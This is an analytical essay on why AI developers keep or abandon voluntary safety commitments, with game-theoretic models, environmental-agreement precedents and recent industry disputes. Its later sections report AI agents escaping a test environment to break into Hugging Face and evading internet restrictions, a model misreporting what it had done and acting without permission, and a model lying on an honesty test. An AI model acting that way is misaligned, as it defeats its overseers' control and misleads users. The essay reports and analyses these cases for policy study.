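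A disclosure still has to convince people. In the dispute over OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, most customers could not judge whether the company or its critics were right. An accusation backed by internal documents is easier to believe than an anonymous claim. If customers left after every accusation, true or false, honest developers would suffer too. In the formula from the media model, q₀ would rise along with q, and the incentive to comply might not grow.

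### When an industry shares one reputation

After a scandal at one AI company, customers and voters may conclude that AI in general is unsafe. Suppose the scandal costs the industry $600 million in profit and six companies have equal shares of the market. If people blame only the company responsible, it loses the full $600 million, and a 4.2% chance of exposure deters a breach worth $25 million. If they blame all six equally, the company loses $100 million, and the chance of exposure has to be 25%. With 24 companies, each would lose only $25 million, and exposure would have to be certain.

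Shared blame also weakens the reward for good behaviour, because a developer that keeps every promise can still lose customers over a rival's breach. Once a series of scandals has ruined the industry's reputation, a further breach does little more damage, so even a careful developer has less reason to keep its promises.

But shared blame also gives rivals a reason to police one another. In the six-company example, the five innocent companies together lose $500 million from a breach that earned them nothing. They would gain by paying for joint inspections or expelling the offender from an industry body, although each would prefer the others to bear the cost.

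The alternative is to help customers tell companies apart, for instance by publishing scores for how well each one keeps its promises. Airlines could tell Boeing from Airbus, and California suspended Cruise's permits without shutting down every robotaxi company. AI customers can quickly compare the speed and price of two models, but they have no similar way to find out which developer skipped a safety test.

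## Joining, weakening and leaving a voluntary standard

A legislature can in principle make up for rare audits with a heavier penalty. A voluntary standard is less able to do this, because a developer that dislikes the penalty can refuse to join, leave or, if it wrote the standard itself, change the wording.

### The range of workable penalties

A heavy penalty may deter even an honest developer from joining a standard, because auditors make mistakes and rules can be unclear. Anthropic (2026), announcing a new version of its safety policy, reported that some of its models had come close to the policy's capability thresholds and that its staff could not tell whether the models had crossed them. Anthropic added the safeguards tied to those thresholds anyway. A developer that left them out in good faith could be penalized if an auditor read the same test results differently.

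So an honest developer faces a false sanction probability, q₀, as well as the cost of complying. Let M be the net value of membership, meaning what the developer gains from belonging minus what compliance costs. If staying out is worth zero, the developer has three choices:

1. Joining and complying is worth M − q₀ × F.
2. Joining and breaking the standard is worth M + G − q × F.
3. Staying out is worth 0.

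Complying is better than breaking the standard if (q − q₀) × F > G. This is the compliance condition with false sanctions included, as in the model of news media. Complying is better than staying out if q₀ × F < M, which is the participation condition. Together they set a lower and an upper limit on the penalty:

G/(q − q₀) < F < M/q₀

Suppose, with amounts in billions of dollars, that belonging is worth 0.48 and compliance costs 0.20, so M is 0.28. Breaking the standard saves the 0.20 and earns another 0.35, but hiding the breach costs 0.10, so G is 0.45. If q is 0.5 and q₀ is 0.06, the penalty must be between 1.02 (0.45/0.44) and 4.67 (0.28/0.06) for the developer to join and comply. The developer joins and cheats if the penalty is smaller, and stays out if it is larger.

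The table shows what happens as q falls and everything else stays the same.

| Chance that a breach is punished (q) | Lowest penalty that deters a breach | Highest penalty an honest developer accepts | Does any penalty work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.02 | 4.67 | Yes |
| 0.30 | 1.88 | 4.67 | Yes |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 4.67 | Yes |
| 0.17 | 4.09 | 4.67 | Barely |
| 0.15 | 5.00 | 4.67 | No |
| 0.10 | 11.25 | 4.67 | No |

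The range disappears when the two limits meet. Rearranging them shows that a workable penalty exists only if

q/q₀ > 1 + G/M

This condition does not depend on the penalty F. In the example, 1 + 0.45/0.28 is about 2.6, so a guilty developer must be at least 2.6 times as likely to be punished as an innocent one. If the probability of punishing an innocent developer, q₀, is 0.06, the probability of punishing a guilty one, q, must be above about 0.16. If q is only 0.10, no penalty makes the developer join and comply. It joins and cheats if the penalty is below 7.3 and stays out if the penalty is higher.

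This result depends on q₀ staying at 0.06 while q falls. That could happen if auditors became worse at finding breaches but accused innocent developers as often as before, or if most false accusations came from rivals and the press. If auditors instead did equally good work at fewer companies, q₀ would fall too, because they would examine innocent developers less often. Halving the number of audits would cut q to 0.25 and q₀ to 0.03, and the workable range would shift upward, to between 2.05 and 9.33.

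Rare audits alone therefore don't eliminate the range of workable penalties, but they can make even the lowest of them too large to impose. With a tenth as many audits as in the original example, the penalty would have to be at least $10.2 billion, more than six times the largest fine the EU could impose on the developer with $52 billion in revenue.

Reducing false sanctions widens the range at both ends. If a right of appeal halved q₀ to 0.03 without letting any guilty developers off, the range would be between 0.96 and 9.33. In practice, appeals let some guilty developers off and delay the penalty for the rest, so the improvement would be smaller.

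The example also assumes a risk-neutral developer. A risk-averse one would already refuse to join at some penalty below 4.67.

### What membership is worth

Raising M raises the highest penalty that developers will accept. *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements* (Delmas and Terlaak) gives three reasons why firms join environmental agreements with regulators: to lighten their regulatory burden, develop new skills before their competitors do, and show customers that they behave responsibly.

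Governments directly control how regulators treat firms that join a voluntary standard. Innes and Sam (2008) contrast two programmes of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). One promised to treat participants and non-participants alike in enforcement. The later Performance Track programme let its members report less often and gave them more flexible air permits and faster reviews of water permits. The nearest equivalents for AI are modest. Following the EU's code of practice makes compliance easier to prove, and a voluntary audit in California may help somewhat in court.

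Recruitment may matter more to AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then nearly always become more interested in those practices. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes him in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that applicants may praise a practice because they want the job.

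M excludes benefits that outsiders also receive. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, notes that a firm can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining. Similarly, if a safety standard improves the reputation of the whole AI industry, a developer that stays out benefits too.

Membership may also become more valuable as others join, because customers recognise the label and more rivals accept the same restraint. Suppose membership is worth 0.8 times the share of the industry that has joined, so that the 0.48 in the example corresponds to 60% coverage. With q at 0.5 and q₀ at 0.06, no penalty works until about a third of the industry has joined. A standard that could be sustained at 60% coverage might therefore never grow beyond its first few members.

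### Joining to avoid a law

A government can also encourage firms to join by making the alternative worse. *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997) models a regulator and a polluter bargaining over a voluntary agreement under the threat of a law. Their later article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), concludes that whether such agreements are good or bad for the environment depends largely on how likely the law is and who has the stronger bargaining position.

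For example, suppose a law would cost a developer $100 million, and the developer sees a 40% chance that the law will pass if it refuses to sign. Refusing costs it $40 million on average, so it will accept a voluntary standard that costs up to $40 million. If the standard lets the developer choose cheaper methods, matching the law's full strictness might cost only $80 million. The developer would then accept a standard up to half as strict as the law.

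A regulator that cares only about safety expects 40% of the law's benefit if the talks fail, so it will accept any agreement that delivers more than that. The agreed standard will therefore be between 40% and 50% as strict as the law. If the chance of a law were 80%, the standard would be between 80% and 100% as strict. The developer saves money in both cases, but the public gets a strict standard only if the threat of a law is serious.

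The threat of legislation also has to last. Legislators may lose interest once an industry has signed an agreement, and a developer that no longer expects a law has less reason to comply with the agreement.

When several firms are involved, each would like the others to do enough to prevent legislation. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, studied an industry that must meet a joint emissions target or face a tax. They found that some firms have an incentive to take part even though the rest free-ride. A firm will stay in if leaving would trigger the tax and the tax would cost it more than taking part. For the same reason, a few leading AI developers might accept a standard while smaller ones ignored it.

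*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) offers a less favourable explanation for programmes in which the government provides only publicity and modest technical help. Governments may use them because political opposition has already made a tax impossible, so the agreement isn't what prevents legislation. The White House Accord looks more like this kind of agreement, at least for federal law.

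### Small or shallow agreements

Countries that share a river or an atmosphere face the participation problem with no authority that can force them to join a treaty or stay in it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied such treaties using two models. Barrett concludes that in both models, when many countries share the resource, treaties can do little to improve on what would happen without cooperation.

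A simplified example with six AI developers shows why. Each unit of a developer's safety effort benefits all six developers, including itself, by 1. The effort costs the developer half the square of the number of units. A developer acting alone makes one unit of effort, because more would cost it more than it gained. Members of an agreement choose the effort that is best for the group, so two members make two units each, three make three each, and so on. The last column shows what a member would earn if it left and the remaining members adjusted their effort.

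| Members | Effort per member | Payoff for a member that stays | Payoff for a member that leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 13.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 25.5 |

Each of the six developers earns 5.5 without an agreement, and all would be far better off with full membership. But any one of them could then leave, cut its effort to one unit and earn 25.5 while the other five kept working. The largest agreement that nobody gains by leaving has three members. Total effort is then 12 units, compared with 6 without an agreement and 36 with full membership. The limit is still three members if there are 100 developers.

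The six developers could instead keep everyone in by asking for less. But if the others carry on unchanged when one developer leaves, the only effort level that gives nobody a reason to leave is one unit, which each would have made anyway. An agreement like this one therefore either has few members or asks them for little more than they would do without it.

In Barrett's second model, countries can retaliate year after year, but only with punishments that they would still want to carry out after another country had cheated. This rules out many of the harshest threats.

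Besides making enforceable contracts, AI developers can set up an industry body that reserves some benefits, such as a safety certificate, for its members. In the example, a benefit worth 7.5 to each member would be enough to keep all six in.

*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) argues that a climate agreement must enforce participation as well as compliance. Trade restrictions against outsiders could do both, but Barrett warns that restrictions strong enough to work might not be credible or legitimate. He recommends splitting the problem into separate, linked agreements for individual gases. AI developers could similarly agree to protect model weights, which benefits each of them directly, without first settling how fast to release new models.

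### Who joined Responsible Care

The chemical industry provides unusually good evidence on who joins a standard that has no penalties. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade association, started its Responsible Care programme in 1989, after the deadly 1984 accident at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal had damaged the whole industry's reputation. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30% to 14% during the 1980s.

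Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices, and the association required all its members to adopt them. The codes told companies to run certain programmes but set no limits on pollution. A company could meet the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress each year with no outside check required, and the association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

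King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with non-members using reports to the EPA from 3,606 facilities, belonging to about 1,500 firms, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business.

Large companies, well-known ones and those that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to belong, and so were dirtier companies. King and Lenox's estimates imply that, for an otherwise average firm, emissions one standard deviation above the norm for its line of business raised the chance of membership from about 3% to 5%. Being in a line of business that was dirtier by one standard deviation raised it to about 9%.

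Economists call it adverse selection when a programme attracts the firms with the most to hide. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats it as one of the main challenges for self-regulation, along with members that shirk and outsiders that free-ride. But dirty firms may also have joined because they had the most to learn. King and Lenox add that members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were.

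Responsible Care members' emissions relative to similar facilities improved more slowly than those of non-members, by about a ninth of a standard deviation a year. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test has little statistical power because it relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care failed to speed up improvement among its members, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

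The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990, yearly reductions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members but only about 2 points among members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped indirectly by drawing critics' attention to companies outside it. Their models explain only a small part of the variation between firms, so other causes are possible.

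In the model's terms, membership had some value and the expected penalty for breaking the standard was close to zero, so a developer would join and comply only when it wanted to.

#### Inspectors and expulsion

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects US nuclear plants. The institute twice showed its assessments to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies and less competition than the chemical industry, so the regulator's involvement may not fully explain the difference.

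King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure groups or the threat of government regulation. The more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance. *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (Duke Chronicle, 2002) reports that the chemical industry had by then replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification.

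An association that cannot impose fines can still expel a member. Unlike a fine, expulsion leaves a developer roughly where it would have been if it had never joined. Apart from the embarrassment, the risk of being expelled by mistake therefore gives an honest developer no reason to stay out.

Expulsion is limited as a penalty because a developer that cheats loses only the future value of membership. Suppose the amounts in the earlier example are annual, with M at 0.28, q at 0.5 and q₀ at 0.06, and expulsion is permanent. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, the loss is about 1.6, which is more than the 1.02 needed for deterrence. If δ is 0.7, the loss is only about 0.6. Expulsion therefore works best on developers that expect to need the standard for years.

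### Rewriting the promise

A developer that wrote its own standard can change the text and comply with the new version. Suppose it loses K by doing so, through bad press, unhappy staff and lost trust. It loses G by complying with the original rule and q times F on average by secretly breaking it. The developer will choose the option with the smallest loss. If G is 0.45 and K is 0.2, rewriting the rule is better for the developer than complying, so no fine will make it follow the original. A larger fine only moves it from a secret breach to an open revision, which the public can at least see.

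The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, which promised stricter safeguards as models became more capable. The May 2025 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep the risks acceptable. Many readers took this as a promise to pause if the safeguards weren't ready.

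Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the safeguards already in place, but protecting model weights against the most capable state-backed thieves is now only a recommendation for the industry.

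The company's main argument is that the danger depends on all developers together. If a careful developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic gave three further reasons:

- Tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for joint action.
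- The political climate had turned against regulation, and safety had made little headway at the federal level.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. A report by the research organisation RAND judged its top level of security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably need help from national security agencies.

The second reason fits the model of legislative threats. As a law becomes less likely, a developer has less to gain from a strict voluntary standard.

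#### What still binds the company

Some of the new duties depend on what competitors are doing. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may end the delay once it believes it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, it will match their precautions or delay until it can.

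These promises are easier to keep than the old one because they apply when the company gives up least by keeping them. A company loses little by waiting if it has a long lead, or by being careful if its rivals are equally careful. The promises don't apply in a close race against a careless rival, which is where G is largest. The company also decides for itself whether the conditions hold, and it acknowledges in the policy that it will often lack the information to be sure.

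There is no notice period for further changes either. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose them, the board approves them, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the new text until the day it takes effect. It issued three more versions by the end of May 2026, and a fourth, version 3.4, in July. A six-month notice period would make it much harder to rewrite a rule in response to a rival's launch.

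Version 3.0 also added regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals, which the company calls non-binding. One goal, which Anthropic set and judged itself, was an automated method for finding ways around its biological-weapons safeguards. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that this goal was complete in October, almost three months early.

#### Critics and defenders

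Williams and Freund, who wrote *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* for the research organisation GovAI, at first disliked the change but came to view it more favourably. They worried mainly that the company had become more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Under the old promise, releasing a model without the safeguards would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action. A report that admits the risk and explains why the company is going ahead will not provoke the same reaction. They also feared that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own rules.

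But Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they thought it better to admit this than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. The old promise also gave the company a reason to avoid declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. Williams and Freund still thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its rivals, such as a minimum number of safety staff or board approval before releasing the most capable models.

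The old promise was weaker than it looked. The first version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. The second let it lower its safeguards if another developer had passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but concedes that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was binding itself. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic failed to correct that impression. They say some people now trust its other promises less, and that loss of trust is part of K.

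A company can also hold back without having promised to. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei called the delays costly, but the company's shares rose on the news (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). If investors reward caution, G may be smaller than developers assume, but one rise in a share that had been trading for less than two weeks is weak evidence that they do.

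Other companies have written similar exits into their frameworks. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI publicly acknowledged the adjustment and kept its own protections stronger than the rival's. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, whether the company adopted its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

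Such clauses protect a careful developer from being the only one to hold back, but they also make each company's promise depend on the others'. If one developer drops a safeguard, a second may invoke its clause, and a third may then cite both as justification. As with retaliation, a false alarm about a rival could start the same sequence.

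## How AI companies have kept their voluntary commitments

If the models are roughly right, developers keep a voluntary commitment while it is easy to keep and look for a way around it once it becomes burdensome. The record from 2023 to 2026 is only a rough test of that prediction, because outsiders see just part of what the companies do.

### The White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies accepted eight voluntary commitments that the White House had drawn up with them. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored how well the companies had kept them by the end of 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its models to find flaws (red-teaming). A company scored one point if it had published enough evidence that it met an indicator,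 and zero otherwise. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
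| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither passed automatically; the others averaged 84% |
| Public reporting | 64% | All 16 described what their models can do; five published safety evaluations |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | Very vague wording, such as "protecting children" |
| Sharing information | 53% | All 16 belonged to a government consortium; two had agreements giving the government access to models |
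| Red-teaming | 35% | Eight used outside testers; two covered every risk listed |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | No company met the indicator on helping citizens understand AI |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% | Ten or eleven companies scored zero |

The commitment on model weights ranks last whichever of the study's two averages is used. The averages differ because the study scores the software company Palantir at zero in one place and 100% in another.

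A zero means that Wang and colleagues didn't find enough public evidence that a company had kept a commitment, not that the company had broken it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company could have an excellent programme for catching employees who steal from it, and keep the programme secret to avoid helping them. Secrecy is a much weaker excuse for the low score on flaw reporting, because outsiders can't claim a reward that no one has announced. Some companies may have thought that the flaw-reporting commitment didn't suit their business, but half of all the companies scored zero on it.

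The scores can also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company acted against the same goal elsewhere. Meta earned its child-protection point by partnering with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

The study covers only companies that signed, so it can't show whether signing changed their behavior. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%, though both groups had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were closer to the first group's existing business practices. If so, a high score may reflect what a company would have done anyway.

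### The Seoul commitments

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Some had also signed the White House commitments, and the new signatories included companies from outside the US, such as Mistral AI, Samsung and Zhipu. The main US developers promised to maintain and follow safety frameworks with risk thresholds that would trigger specific safeguards.

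Anthropic had published its framework eight months before the summit. Google DeepMind first published its framework in May 2024, shortly before the summit, and updated it in February 2025. OpenAI updated its framework in April 2025. According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, xAI published a draft in February 2025 that consisted largely of placeholders, and a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that made several of the accusations described below, so she is an interested party.

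Gallagher cites the International AI Safety Report 2026, a review guided by more than 100 experts, which counted 12 companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025. At least four of the 16 Seoul signatories therefore did neither that year. The review found that the frameworks' effectiveness remained uncertain and that outsiders had done little to check compliance. Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to verify, and there is far less evidence on whether companies follow their frameworks.

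### Disputed releases

The best-known dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. In the model's safety report, OpenAI called it the first launch it was treating as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. It applied the rating as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. Under the framework, OpenAI will not release a model rated High until safeguards are in place (Fortune, 2026).

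OpenAI did apply some safeguards. Its *Cyber Safety* describes how the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to divert high-risk traffic to a less capable model. These measures protect against misuse by customers. The Midas Project claims that the framework also required safeguards against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI released the model without them.

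According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the wording of its framework was ambiguous. It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and that its internal experts agreed. But it acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy.

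Critics found the wording clear. The Midas Project added that even if it was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release, not in the safety report published with the model. This objection is stronger because it holds whichever reading is right. A company that writes a rule, interprets it and judges its own compliance can settle every doubt in its own favour. People are also less likely to notice when a company reinterprets a rule than when it openly rewrites one.

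The office of California's attorney general, who enforces SB 53, told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

#### Other accusations

In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI again, this time of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised in its May 2026 Frontier Governance Framework (Forlini, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, 2026). The framework provides for a risk level from one to three in each of four categories, including loss of control (Capital, *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, 2026). The Midas Project found no such levels for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra.

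OpenAI said it complied with the law. It said it had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, and that the newer document described how its practices met regulatory requirements. The Midas Project objected that the older framework has no separate category for loss of control. Anyone can check whether the levels appear in the safety reports, whereas the argument over GPT-5.3-Codex requires measuring the model's autonomy.

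According to Gallagher, xAI's August 2025 framework barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, the company released a model that lied 71.9% of the time, arguing that the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit.

In its framework, Google promises to run new evaluations when an update brings meaningful new capabilities. In February 2026 an updated version of its Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations covered it. It then said that it had also run additional evaluations and that these confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report, and Gallagher infers that Deep Think had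 been running on the new model all along. If Google ran the extra evaluations, it may have kept its promise to test while leaving outsiders unable to check.

These cases can't show how often companies break their promises, because a watchdog looks for breaches and doesn't report the releases that complied. In each case where the company's explanation is known, the company argued that the rule didn't apply or that it had already complied, and did not claim the right to ignore its own framework.

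#### California's lawsuit

The first major official action came on 16 November 2026, when California sued OpenAI over an incident in July. AI agents that the company was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attorney general called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI's safety promises are deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since July.

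The state bases its claims on unfair competition and public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, plus any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each for both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. A court could count violations differently, and an order to give up profits could cost far more. No court has ruled on the allegations.

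### Pauses and a shelved model

Most of the evidence on the other side comes from the months after the Hugging Face attack. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow frontier development, and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed part of his plan. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also planned to set up a joint standards body by early 2027.

Later that month OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. It then cancelled the release of a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the reasons OpenAI gave the Wall Street Journal. Astra was worse than its predecessor at telling users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside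 tools when that might be unsafe.

The cost of cancelling is hard to estimate. Under the assumptions used earlier for a developer with revenue of $52 billion, each week without a new model costs $25 million. But OpenAI had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a month before, and it hoped to train later models from the same base, which would save much of the work. Altman described the decision as normal, saying the model wouldn't have been good for users. A model that misleads its users about what it has done is a poor product as well as a safety problem, so a company that cared only about profit might also have held it back.

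Anthropic paused new releases on 30 November. With a six-week delay, early training of its next model could start around mid-January 2027, so it was too early in December to tell whether the company would wait the full six weeks. It is unclear how long OpenAI's September pause lasted.

One company's restraint also reduces what its rivals lose by holding back. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz argued that Anthropic could hold back its own largest models until the end of the year because its Opus 5.5 was already ahead. Anthropic did pause two months later. The timing doesn't prove that it was responding to OpenAI's withdrawal, but the pacing model predicts that a leading firm would wait in this kind of situation.

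### Embedded evaluators

Amodei's plan began with letting outside evaluators work inside the company with roughly the same access as an employee. Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Both companies have since let evaluators in or signed agreements to do so, on very different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six independent evaluators from METR had moved into its offices. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that they have a desk, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, confidential exchanges with lawyers or the design of the models, though Anthropic may share the design when the stakes justify it. METR can publish its findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow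 categories agreed in advance, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the redactions go too far.

These terms took some bargaining. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said both companies still wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators published as late as 5 October. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It still reserves the right to approve reports by evaluators it hasn't worked with before.

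Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already ran a joint business group, and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR, a non-profit, fits that rule better than Faculty.

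OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, the day California sued it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall well short of Altman's promise:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; it can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |
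| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own safety tests | Six weeks at first; no public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under the White House Accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible. The Accord sets no standard for access, so almost any serious outside assessment would satisfy it. Altman's own promise was more demanding. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, which is the question in the disputed releases. The agreements could therefore reveal a great deal about OpenAI's models without making broken promises much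 more likely to be caught.

Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. In October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this and said it remained committed to embedding assessors. Employees will tell evaluators less if they believe the fired researchers, whoever is right.

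Even evaluators with good access face limits on what they can conclude. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the settings of the test. This is less of a problem for judging whether a company kept a promise to run a test than for judging whether a model is dangerous, since an evaluator can establish from records whether the company ran the test.

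### What compliance reveals about motives

A company may keep a promise because keeping it costs little, because it fears a penalty, or because it cares about safety. Let v be the amount a company would give up to keep its word even if no one would ever find out. The compliance condition then becomes

q × F + v ≥ G

An outsider who sees a company comply learns only that v and the expected penalty together are at least as large as G. If G is close to zero, the outsider learns nothing about v, but if G is large and the expected penalty is small, v must be large.

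The promises that would reveal most about a company's motives are the hardest to observe. Suppose that half of all companies care about safety, and that those companies keep an easy promise 95% of the time while the others keep it 90% of the time. An observer who sees a company keep it should raise the probability that the company cares from 50% to only 51%. Now suppose the promise is harder to keep. Companies that care keep it 60% of the time, and the others 10%. Learning that a company kept this promise would raise the probability from 50% to 86%, but outsiders can't easily check whether it did.

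Companies' scores on the White House commitments help distinguish between some of these explanations. It is safest to compare commitments that outsiders can check, because scores for the others depend on both what companies did and what they chose to disclose. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which helps to sell them, but only five published safety evaluations, which cost money and may contain bad news. This suggests that cost mattered a great deal and that companies had little fear of being seen to fall short. The low score for protecting model weights can't support the same conclusion, because that work is both expensive and secret.

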